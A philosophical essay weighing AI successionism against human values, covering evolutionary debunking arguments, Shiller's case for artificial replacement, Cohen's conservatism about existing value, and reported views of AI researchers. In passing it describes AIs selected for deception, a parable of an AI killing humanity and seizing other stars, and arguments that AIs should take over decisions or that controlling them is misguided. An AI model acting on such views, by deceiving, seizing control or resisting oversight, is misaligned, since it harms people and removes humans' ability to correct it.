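# Existing value as a reason to keep human values rather than hand over to AI successors

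## The question, and why the origin of human values matters to it

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial beings to replace humanity. These AI successors would live in the future, value things in it and shape it in our place. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), according to which successionists believe AIs could become our moral superiors and so think it wrong even to align them with human values. Aligning them means building them to share or serve those values. Torres dislikes the label because it hides a larger group who also want something posthuman to supplant our species, but want it to be a transformed version of us. A more resigned attitude is also common. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation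 with someone at a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over humanity forever. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying.

Opponents of successionism can argue that the successors might turn out badly, but it is harder to know what they should argue if the successors would turn out well.

Suppose engineers can build successors who would live better than people do. They would suffer less, understand more and treat one another more kindly. But they would care nothing for family, music or burying the dead, and would care intensely about pursuits that don't interest humans. Everyone now alive gets to live out a full and comfortable life, people stop having children, and the successors inherit the world. (The case deliberately leaves out killing, since an objection to killing would settle the matter without any discussion of values.)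 One person refuses the offer. She agrees that the successors would live better, and her only reason for refusing is that human life and the things humans care about already exist and are ours.

It isn't obvious whether that is a reason or just reluctance. Part of the difficulty is that people defend human values in three different ways and tend to run them together:

1. Human values are correct. Family really does matter, and a successor who doesn't see this is making a mistake.
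2. Human values are better than the alternative. They may be wrong in places, but they are closer to the mark than whatever the successors would put in their place.
3. Human values are the ones we have. However they rank against others, they are here, people have built their lives around them, and that counts in favour of keeping them.

Most people would probably reach for correctness or superiority first. The standard reply to both is about evolution.

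### The debunking argument

Humans care about their children, resent cheats and fear death, and natural selection seems to explain why. Had our ancestors lived differently, we would care about other things and feel just as sure of them. Philosophers call reasoning of this kind a debunking argument: it takes away the justification for a belief by showing that what caused the belief does not track the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form. For any claim *p* about what is good, bad or worth doing, the evolutionary version runs:

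1. *Causal premise.* We believe *p* because we have an intuition that *p*, and there is an evolutionary explanation of that intuition.
2. *Epistemic premise.* Evolution does not track the truth about value.
3. *Conclusion.* So we are not justified in believing *p*.

The origin of a belief matters most when the believer has no further reasons to give for it. When there are reasons, a familiar objection to arguing from origins applies. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonizing skin disease. Even if they did, a critic would still have to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave. But people asked why pain is bad, or why their children matter, soon reach an intuition they can't justify further, and its origin is then most of what there is to examine. Someone who learned that she had formed a belief by tossing a coin would have to give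 it up. The debunker thinks that natural selection, like the coin toss, shapes beliefs independently of whether they are true.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes the best-known case for the causal premise. Street lists judgements found across cultures and periods: that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should treat well those who have treated us well. Street then considers the opposite of each. Creatures who saw danger as a reason to walk into it, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants, and such judgements are not common among people. Chimpanzees show something like the human pattern. They seem to feel that another animal's grooming or food sharing calls for help in return.

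The influence is indirect. In Street's account, we inherited basic tendencies to respond in certain ways, not judgements such as "one ought to repay favours". Reflective judgement arrived later and built on those tendencies. Heylighen (2026) gives a simpler example of the same kind of mechanism in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste stands in for the selection that would otherwise have killed it. With different tendencies, we would have made different judgements. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, men would sometimes have felt that circumstances demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not much have held it against them.

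The details are speculative, as Street says, and Kahane calls the causal premise extremely ambitious as an empirical claim. But it doesn't depend on any one evolutionary story. If some human loyalty came from genetic drift (random change in how common a gene is) rather than adaptation, the loyalty would be harder to defend, because drift is even more a matter of chance.

A defender of human values will want to dispute the epistemic premise, because eyesight also comes from natural selection and we trust it. Street calls this defence the tracking account. It holds that ancestors who could grasp what they really had reason to do left more offspring, so selection favoured that ability. Street's rival explanation, the adaptive link account, doesn't assume that our value judgements are true. It holds that judging that favours deserve a return led people to help those who had helped them, and that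 this was advantageous, much as it is advantageous to pull a hand from a hot surface by reflex. Street argues that this account is simpler and clearer and explains more. It does seem simpler, at least. Explaining why animals see cliffs requires mentioning cliffs, because the animals that missed them fell off. But we can explain why people repay favours by what happens to those who don't, without assuming that repaying favours is good.

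This leads to the dilemma in Street's title, which faces anyone who believes in truths about value that don't depend on us. If they say that natural selection had nothing to do with those truths, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Our values would match the truths only by extraordinary luck. If they say that selection tracked the truths, they are making a scientific claim, and a rival hypothesis explains our values better.

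### Realism, and values that depend on attitudes

The person facing that dilemma is a realist about value. Realism, which Kahane calls objectivism, is the view that at least some things are good or bad, or give us reasons to act, independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist thinks Hitler was depraved, and that this would still be true even if the rest of us came to approve of him after long reflection.

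On the opposing view, things are good because creatures value them, or would still value them after testing each of their attitudes against the rest. People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would drop the thought on reflection. But the whole set of attitudes can't be right or wrong, because there is no further fact beyond them for it to match.

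The debunking argument needs realism. Kahane points out that its epistemic premise makes little sense otherwise, because if there is no independent truth for our attitudes to track, evolution can't have made them miss it. Street agrees, and uses the dilemma to argue against realism, not against values such as love for one's children. A successionist who dismisses human values as accidents of evolution is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that there is an independent truth about value that those values could have missed.

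### What happens to the three defences

If realism is true, the debunking argument applies to the belief that human values are correct. The woman who refuses the successors is sure that family matters, but natural selection would have made her just as sure even if it didn't. Realism also allows that the successors may be right where she is wrong. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are objective and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will come to hold them whether or not its designers want it to, and will depart from human values only where those values don't match the truth. Both assumptions are large, and the paper claims only a decent chance of this outcome, since nobody knows how such truths are discovered. Still, a realist can't treat the successors' disagreement with us as evidence in itself that they are wrong.

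The seemingly more modest claim that human values are better than the alternative has the same problem, because a comparison needs a standard. If the standard is human values, human values will come out best, but Street's lion-like people could use the same method to favour their own. A natural reply is that humans can reflect on their inherited tendencies and have rejected many of them. Street responds that reflection always tests some value judgements using others, so if selection has contaminated all of them, it has also contaminated the ones used to test the others.

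This is probably the most contestable step. Kahane finds it extremely implausible that every evaluative belief has a straightforward evolutionary explanation, given how much values vary across cultures and periods. If some beliefs are free of evolutionary influence, reflection can build on them. But Kahane also thinks that would-be debunkers greatly underestimate how far that influence extends, and doubts that the beliefs left after removing all the affected ones would resemble any current moral theory.

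None of this favours the successors. Kahane stresses that debunking arguments show only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. They can also undermine both sides of a dispute. The claim that the successors would live better rests partly on the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which Kahane counts among the most obvious candidates for debunking.

The argument that selection discredits our values also threatens concern for everyone alike. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that such concern escapes the argument because selection would not have favoured it. Kahane replies with the example of a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. If counting grass is pointless, telling him to count all the grass in the world doesn't help. Likewise, if selection discredits our concern for those close to us, it also undermines any concern for everyone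 that we reach by reasoning from it.

Successionists' beliefs also have causes. A forum post, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, treats successionism as one way people relieve an inner tension, alongside more popular justifications such as the claim that it is better if "the good guys" develop powerful AI. The successors' values would have causes too. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AIs that are selfish and good at deception. If he is right, selection among AIs looks no more likely to track the truth about value than selection among apes was.

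So the debunking argument, taken to its conclusion, more or less favors neither human values nor those of AI successors, which doesn't help someone who wants to argue that human values are correct or better.

If value instead depends on attitudes, the debunking argument no longer applies, but this only partly restores the two defences. Human values can be correct by the standard that human attitudes set, so "correct" means something close to "ours, after reflection". Successors with settled attitudes of their own could also be correct by their own standard, and no standard outside both sets of attitudes could rank one above the other.

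That is why the remaining defence, that human values are the ones we have, attracts attention. It doesn't claim that they rank above anything else, so there is no belief about their rank for a debunker to undermine. (Someone still has to believe that existing things give us reasons to keep them, and whether *that* belief survives debunking is a separate question.)

Stating this defence requires two concepts. A bearer of value is a particular thing that is valuable, such as a person, a painting or a practice, as distinct from the amount of value it has. A thing has noninstrumental value if it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. Money is the standard example of something that lacks noninstrumental value. In a case from Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), you pick up a $10 bill that a stranger dropped, just as one of your own blows away and lands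 in the stranger's hands. Neither of you has anything to regret, because a banknote is valuable only as a means. A thing's noninstrumental value need not come from its own features. Nebel suggests that a dress of Princess Diana's might be valuable for its own sake because it was hers.

If a museum burned a fine painting to make way for a slightly finer one, its collection would be more valuable, but many people feel that something would be wrong with this despite the gain. Conservatism about value, which has nothing to do with party politics, supports this reaction. It holds that there is reason to keep something valuable that already exists, even when a replacement would be as valuable or more so.

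In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias of this kind, towards keeping what has value even when something of greater value could replace it. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Samuel Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from our existing attachments and our disposition to preserve what we value, and do not depend on a duty to promote the good.

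## The impartial case for AI successors, and the impartial reply

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should let itself die out and leave the planet to artificial creatures who would live better. The woman who refused the successors would have to answer this argument.

Shiller's reasoning follows the impartial view, which judges outcomes by how good they are, no matter who benefits. A happy life counts the same whether a human or a machine lives it. The best-known defenders of this view are utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. But Shiller doesn't assume utilitarianism. He declines to say what explains our obligations to future generations and starts from a principle that many non-utilitarians accept, so rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to refute his argument.

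### Shiller's argument

He makes two assumptions about artificial minds. The first is that we will be able to make minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we want. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and appreciate mathematics. He admits that the claim about consciousness is controversial, and he defends it only briefly. He argues that if neurons produce behaviour through what they do, and we can copy that, then we can build creatures that act as we do. We would then be under considerable pressure to believe that they have experiences too.

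The second assumption is that it will be comparatively easy to leave human failings out of AI successors. Selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we age, want things we can't have, treat one another cruelly and hold grudges against outsiders. Shiller sees no reason why a designer would have to pass these traits on.

The moral part of the argument uses two principles:

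- *Future Nonmaleficence Principle.* We should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who will exist.
- *Future Beneficence Principle.* We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so at comparatively low cost to ourselves, even if our choice affects who will exist.

The clause about who will exist addresses the nonidentity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so they change which people are born. Suppose we keep burning coal, and people two centuries from now live in a hotter and poorer world. Had we stopped, those particular people would never have existed, so if their lives are worth living, we haven't made them worse off. Most people still think burning the coal would be wrong, and the nonmaleficence principle reflects that judgement.

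Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the nonmaleficence principle should also accept the beneficence principle, because no good distinction separates them. He finds the distinction between doing harm and allowing it suspect, because he thinks it gets its appeal from the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it, and neither principle mentions intentions. Another possible distinction is between lowering well-being and failing to raise it. But if our choices determine who exists, there is usually no particular future person whose well-being we could lower or raise. We can only choose between a population that lives worse and a different population that lives better, so a rule against choosing the worse-off population is also a rule for choosing the better-off one.

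Shiller also argues that if we had to count the harms to future generations and ignore the benefits, we could hardly ever act, because most policies with large long-term effects do some of both. This doesn't fully support his conclusion, since benefits could count for something without counting as much as harms. The point about identity is stronger. If burning coal is wrong even though it leaves no particular person worse off, the wrong must have something to do with how well the future goes, and we can improve the future as well as damage it.

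In a footnote, Shiller considers the objection that we might have a duty not to make the future worse than it was already going to be, but no duty to make it better. He answers that when so much depends on our choice, there may be no default future to compare against. That seems fair for well-being in the distant future, but the present might still serve as a baseline when the question is what to keep.

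Shiller extends the argument from future people to machines using the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the same reasoning favours the artificial child, and what the child is made of is morally irrelevant. Shiller also argues that the land, energy and effort that sustain humans could sustain artificial creatures who live better and need less.

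The conclusion, called the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. Shiller thinks it is about as plausible that we should also end all animal life on Earth, because nature involves so much suffering.

His proposal is gentler than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he doesn't call for anyone to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He thinks replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing", but he doesn't claim that people have an obligation to do it, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit them to have natural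 children.

Shiller also has to show that replacing humanity would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, because the beneficence principle applies only in that case. He sees no reason why the last humans must feel the despair and loneliness one might expect, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. If he is wrong about that, the principle doesn't apply and his argument fails.

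### The objections Shiller answers

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes human life better. On this view, achievements matter partly because they are difficult, and a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. He accepts much of this, but argues that it would be remarkable luck if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that we don't behave as if it had. For example, we don't teach children to manage money badly so that their later solvency will mean more. And if some limitations do improve a life, designers could include them in artificial creatures, which could die, gamble or fail at romance.

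Shiller expects improving humans to be harder than creating AI successors. Our bodies weren't built for easy repair, and our characters come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one fault may cause another. Even perfected humans would need food and space, which an artificial population might need far less of. The forecast about human enhancement could be wrong, but the point about resources would still hold unless enhancement also greatly reduced what people need to live.

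The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. We don't exterminate gorillas to make room for creatures with better lives, so we shouldn't exterminate ourselves either. Shiller agrees that filling the Earth with identical happy machines would lose something of value. But he replies that designers could make artificial creatures far more varied than humans are, and that humans have been very bad for the diversity of other species. He also doubts it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. And if the human species has value as a species, a token number of people in small communities would probably be enough to preserve it.

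That leaves our attachment to our own kind, which Shiller finds understandable but without any weighty justification. He compares it to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. He suggests three ways sceptics might resist his argument. First, they could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He calls this very reasonable, but it doesn't address the moral question, and better science might reopen the issue. Second, they could say that we owe future generations very little, which few people believe. Third, they could say that our value can't easily be replaced. He admits that he may have missed something, but the only further candidate he mentions is naturalness, and he thinks it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue.

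### Successionism among people who work on AI

Shiller was writing about a future possibility, but people who build AI now discuss it as a plan. In September 2025, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. Staff from the major AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella describes such successors as intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

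In his keynote, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. This is close to Shiller's reasoning, because it places the value in the flame and allows a better torch to replace humanity. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he was at ease with humans not surviving at all, because the AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

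Some supporters of AI successors attach the condition that the successors be conscious. Faggella interviews the British cosmologist Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, in the episode *Martin Rees: If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error with rewards), puts more weight on inevitability. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

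1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

If all four steps are right, succession, either to AIs or to AI-augmented humans, is bound to happen, but that doesn't show that anyone should welcome it. Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, but in *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he moves straight from describing AI as the universe's inevitable next step to saying that we should embrace it with courage and pride.

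His remarks about attitudes are more relevant here. He told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers, and that people who like the present will naturally be more suspicious of change. He thinks the present is "pretty bad". He also warned against feeling entitled to have things always go well for us because we were here first. This directly challenges the woman who refuses, since being here already is part of her reason.

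Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle the matter even if we granted it. Nazis were human, and we would be alarmed at handing power to a future generation of them. People want their children to have good values, not just success.

Sutton said in the same conversation that change should be voluntary, but other remarks of his are hard to reconcile with this. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of a longer article, he compares the wish to control AIs to wanting a button that turns off a misbehaving child. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying that he didn't think human DNA was sacred. Shiller's version is easier to defend because nobody in it dies early.

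Other statements are open to interpretation. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that digital minds should replace us.

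A more moderate group wants to hand over decisions without replacing anyone. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they have met various conditions, including strong evidence that they aren't scheming and a record of good decisions when less is at stake. He argues that designers can aim to make AIs virtuous, whereas evolution never aimed to make humans so. Humans could keep the solar system while the AIs decided about the rest of space. The AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise pursue a compromise among human values.

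Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that the result would be alien to us by arguing that human values will change anyway, and that fixing today's values forever would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. This is a good reason not to freeze every current value, but it doesn't show that it makes no difference who changes our values or what they start from.

Support for handing over control appears substantial, though nobody has measured it well. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company favours it. Williams finds this hard to reconcile with Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements.

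### The argument for delay, and the missing premise

Impartial reasoning also causes difficulties for people who want to slow AI down. A common argument for delay is that almost all the good that could ever happen lies in the future, and would be lost if humanity were destroyed. Even a small reduction in that risk is therefore worth more than getting new technology sooner, and since delaying AI reduces the risk, we should delay.

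This argument works well for an asteroid, which could leave nothing behind. But an AI that displaced humanity would still exist afterwards and might build a civilization. An impartial reasoner needs another premise to count that as the loss of nearly all future value, such as that the AIs would feel nothing, suffer, or build nothing worth having. Without such a premise, the argument seems to rest on a preference for the human species, which the impartial view doesn't allow.

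Concern for people now alive doesn't clearly favour delaying a handover to AI successors. It would be terrible for them if AI killed them, but they could also die during the delay of diseases that AI would have cured. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is low might reasonably prefer speed. We also don't know what an AI civilization would be like. It could be worse than ours or better, so our ignorance by itself doesn't favour either one.

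Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) on anything like the current path. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values unlike ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence someday, but they think one built in a rush would probably ruin the future, even by this broad standard.

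They argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Most possible minds, they say, don't care about making room for others, so a powerful AI would probably take the resources that other civilizations, including alien ones, need. Handing control to an AI that would eliminate all other minds is incompatible with wanting a future full of different kinds of them.

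Soares illustrates this with a parable. Some engineers reassure one another that their AI won't be single-minded and that its values will be complex. The AI then kills everyone, takes over other stars and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures act out drives that the AI picked up in training. The shows are complex, since no two of the figures' utterances are alike, but nobody is watching them. The AI never had feelings, and it has long since had itself taken apart.

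The parable is aimed at people who would be satisfied with complexity, but it also applies to the lab researcher's thought that the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human text. The puppets are worth nothing even though they too carry traces of us.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, not knowing what AIs will value doesn't make good and bad futures equally likely. A good future needs particular things, such as minds that feel and that care about other minds, and most goals leave them out. The argument is weakest when it moves from most *possible* goals to the goals AIs will actually have, because developers don't choose goals at random. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, while Yudkowsky and Soares think we are nowhere near able to choose AIs' goals well. The two sides disagree widely about what AIs will be like, but they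 agree that giving the world to an AI with worthless goals would be a disaster.

### Successors who really would be better

None of this answers Shiller's case, because he assumes that the successors are conscious, caring and flourishing, which rules out the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

To see what objection remains, it helps to separate the process of dying out from the absence of humans afterwards. People disagree about which of these can make extinction bad, and there are three main positions:

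- Only the process matters. Extinction is bad to the extent that it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short.
- The absence matters as well. Even a painless and voluntary extinction could be a great loss.
- The absence would be an improvement, although most people who think this still oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

If only the process matters, there is nothing wrong with Shiller's proposal, and the successors wouldn't even have to be better than us. Shiller himself is closest to the view that our absence would be an improvement, because he wants to make room for happier creatures. Most people who welcome human extinction want instead to end suffering or protect nature.

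Yudkowsky and Soares think the absence matters, as do most people who argue for delay because of the size of the future. But they can disagree about what would be lost. If the loss is the well-being of future people, happy AIs could make up for it. Some writers define "humanity" to include any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. By that definition, replacement by worthy successors isn't human extinction, so someone trying to build those successors can still agree that we must prevent human extinction.

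Yudkowsky and Soares would rather see humans live alongside new kinds of minds. On the impartial view, though, that is better than replacement only if keeping humans adds enough good to outweigh what is given up for it. People's wish to have descendants matters, but so do the wishes and happiness of all the successors who could exist instead. If humans add variety, Shiller can reply that his small communities of humans would provide it. Yudkowsky and Soares also can't object just because values would change, since they regard a future locked into 21st-century values as dystopian.

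*Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for a future shared by humans and AIs, describes an enormous population of barely happy AIs whose total happiness exceeds that of human civilization. It concedes that utilitarianism seems to require trading human civilization for this population, but denies that we must compare populations from an impartial standpoint. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, likewise rejects choosing an AI successor even if it would be "better".

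Shiller's replies work because each objection he considers rests on a good feature of human life, and artificial creatures could have that feature too, or something better. The woman who refuses isn't relying on such a feature, so her refusal is justified only if it matters that human life already exists, or that it is hers.

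## Cohen: reasons to keep the particular valuable things that exist

The woman who refuses the successors can say that human life already exists and that it is hers. Cohen, a socialist who taught at Oxford, thought that both could be reasons to keep a valuable thing. He came to write about them because of a proposal that his college, All Souls, accept outside money, according to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to the posthumous volume that contains "Rescuing Conservatism".

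Cohen could accept that the money would have made All Souls a slightly better college, by whatever standard one likes, and still object because the change would have ended the college as it is. He separates this attitude into three parts.

He calls one of them particular valuing, which means valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, not merely for the value in it. Love is the clearest case. McPherson points out in *Existential Conservatism* that if we met someone with the same good qualities as a person we love, or better ones, we wouldn't think this other person would do just as well. We love the person, though their qualities may explain why they are lovable. Cohen thought that buildings, works of art and institutions could also call for this kind of loyalty.

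Personal valuing is valuing something because of its special relation to oneself. Eaton (2013), in *The Personal, the Political, and the Intellectual*, quotes Cohen's example of his own pencil eraser, which he had used for forty-six years. It started as a cube and wore down to a dingy, roughly round lump. Cohen would have hated to lose it, even if he could have replaced it with one of exactly the same shape and colour.

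These strands differ in who has a reason to keep the valued thing. If a fresco deserves to survive as the valuable thing it is, everyone has some reason to keep it, including people who have never seen it. Cohen had his own reason to keep his eraser, but other people had a reason to keep it only for his sake. Particular valuing therefore offers the more ambitious defence of human life, because if it works, even a visitor from another planet would have some reason to want humans kept.

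The remaining strand of Cohen's view is that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our own aims. He says the least about this strand, and most of his essay concerns particular valuing.

### The charge against the maximizer

Cohen's opponent is the maximizer, who wants the world to contain as much value as possible and doesn't mind which things contain it. Cohen's complaint is that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly finer one treats the old statue as a mere vessel, useful for holding some beauty until a larger vessel comes along. But the statue was valuable for its own sake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

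1. A thing with intrinsic value deserves to be cherished.
2. We don't regard a thing as deserving this if we see no reason to regret its destruction as such.
3. Someone who cares only about value never sees such a reason, because a good enough replacement makes up for any loss.
4. So it is right to have some bias in favour of the valuable things that exist.

Cohen's "intrinsic value" can be read here as noninstrumental value. The second step relies on what cherishing is. I can say I'll value a new coat until something better turns up, but I can't decide to *cherish* it on those terms, although I may correctly predict that my affection won't last. A maximizer will probably attack the first step by saying that friends and children deserve to be cherished but museum pieces only deserve to be admired.

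Suppose a gallery owns a painting worth 5. It could burn that painting to make way for one worth 10, or keep it and acquire another worth 5 for free. Either way the gallery ends up with 10, so a maximizer has no reason to prefer either plan. A conservative prefers to keep the original painting.

If the only alternative to burning the painting is to do nothing, the conservative might still agree to burn it, because the bias isn't absolute. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, writes the rule as a threshold. Let *x* be the intrinsic value of the existing thing, *y* the intrinsic value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing gets. Then the replacement should go ahead only if

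*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

If existing things get an extra weight of 2, a new painting worth 6 doesn't justify burning an existing one worth 5, but a new painting worth 10 does. Cohen admits that conservatives therefore give up some value to keep the valuable things that already exist.

Cohen doesn't say how large the extra weight is. In an early draft he told readers not to expect an answer, because philosophers like him care more about what goes into the cake than about the proportions. Harry (2007) replies in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about the draft, that how much one value counts against another is surely a philosophical question too. Without some answer, Cohen can tell the woman that she has a reason to refuse the successors, but not whether that reason is strong enough.

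Cohen also distinguishes his view from a rule against destroying things. As Bader explains, conservatism sometimes requires us to preserve something, not merely to leave it alone. Under Shiller's proposal, nobody would destroy languages, crafts and religions, but they would disappear when the last people who practise them died. A reason to preserve what exists would count against that, even though a ban on destruction wouldn't forbid it.

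### Which things count as existing

A careful statement of Cohen's principle has to say that the reason to keep a valuable thing begins only when that thing comes into existence. If a replacement's future existence already earned it the same protection, the biases toward the two things would cancel out and only the difference in value would be left, which is what a maximizer considers anyway. On Monday, then, there is a reason to keep the old painting but no matching reason to create the new one. If someone makes the swap on Tuesday, there is a reason to keep the new one on Wednesday.

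But "exists" can't simply mean "exists now". Imagine that something valuable is going to come into existence in the next few years, and that we can act today to prevent its destruction in the distant future. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, observes that a conservative should favour acting, although the thing doesn't exist yet. Cohen himself allowed that we can respect or abuse future things now. In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022), which Quigley discusses, O'Brien has a version of the principle that covers anything whose existence is independent of what anyone does. With the time included, it comes to something like this:

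*If a noninstrumentally valuable thing exists at a certain time, or is going to exist whatever we choose at that time, then we have a reason at that time to preserve it, even if we could replace it with something of equal or greater value.*

This principle covers only part of the human future. Babies due next month will exist whatever we decide about AI, but people who would be born in 2300 will exist only if humanity continues, so the principle gives us no reason to bring them into existence for their own sake. If it supports having descendants at all, it does so because existing things, such as a language, a tradition or the species, need people to carry them on.

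A bias towards things that will exist whatever we choose also has a strange consequence if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable. It would favour AI successors as well as us. Bader points out that when a thing and its replacement are both certain to exist, conservatism gives no special reason to regret the loss. That seems wrong, because if the council is going to demolish a family's house and build another whatever the family does, the family still has something to regret.

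The case is harder when we know there will be a replacement but not which one. For example, some successor may be inevitable, and we may only be able to choose between two designs. One of the two is then bound to exist, but neither in particular is. Bader argues that if certain replacement by *y* leaves nothing to regret, then certain replacement by either *y* or *z* shouldn't either. But then it no longer matters which particular thing exists, as long as one of them does, and this conflicts with Cohen's central claim that particular things matter.

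### Problems with giving existing things extra value

Bader reads Cohen as holding that existing things have additional value, and argues that this creates a further problem. Suppose the painting worth 5 has an extra weight of 2 because it exists, and a possible replacement would be worth 6. Beforehand, the swap would lose 7 and gain 6, so we shouldn't make it. But if someone makes it anyway, the new painting now exists and has its own extra weight of 2. Looking back, we lost 7 and gained 8, so we should be glad of a swap that we should have dreaded beforehand.

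Mistakes also stop being worth correcting. A third painting worth 7.5 would beat the threshold for replacing the first, so we should have chosen it. But if we wrongly chose the painting worth 6, that painting now counts for 8, and we should keep it.

I don't think these results are as bad as they look.

A couple may agree that they should have waited before having a baby, and still be right not to want to exchange their child for the one they would have had later. Their judgement changes because there is now someone to be loyal to. It is less clear that the existence of a painting can change a judgement in the same way.

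Things with negative value cause a different problem. Suppose existing bad things deserve extra hostility, just as existing good things deserve extra protection, so that an existing evil of −5 counts as −7. We should then replace it with a new evil of −6. Once that exists it counts as −8, so we should replace it with one of −7, and so on. Each replacement looks like an improvement, but the world keeps getting worse. Cohen needs some reason why the bias applies only to good things, and Bader complains that Cohen doesn't give one.

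Bader concludes that assigning extra value to existing things is the wrong way to show that they matter in themselves. A more promising approach would be to say that they have a status we must respect. This would also explain why bad things, such as toothaches, are different, since we don't owe them respect.

### Whether respect requires preserving

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we shouldn't care about valuable things merely for the sake of their value, but doubts that this gives us a reason to preserve them. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana while acquiring another of her dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious that you have more to regret than you would if the dresses were merely useful. You could accept the exchange without having cared about the first dress merely for the sake of its value.

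Quigley makes a similar point with Scheffler's example of a painter called Jill. Jill wants to paint new pictures. She isn't trying to increase the amount of artistic value in the world, and she doesn't particularly care about preserving art. She might destroy one of her own works to make another that she knows will be worth less. Neither a maximizer nor a conservative would do that. So someone can care about valuable things rather than value and still have no bias towards the ones that exist.

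Cohen could answer that the bias is basic and needs no deeper explanation. But even a basic principle should give the right results, and Nebel describes several cases where this one doesn't seem to.

We may be sorry when rain washes away a chalk drawing on a pavement, but we have no reason to make it last as long as possible. Cohen said it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear. Nebel replies that even if we could preserve such things forever, we would have no reason to. Part of the drawing's charm may be that it won't last, so a permanent one might be less valuable. But someone who lets the drawing go for that reason is protecting its value at the expense of the drawing, which is what Cohen objects to.

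The chalk drawing matters here because some successionists see humanity in much the same way. If humanity is a stepping stone to something else, as Rees thinks, its disappearance might be a fitting end. A conservative has to explain why human life is more like a cathedral than a chalk drawing. Pointing out that human life exists won't help, since the drawing exists too.

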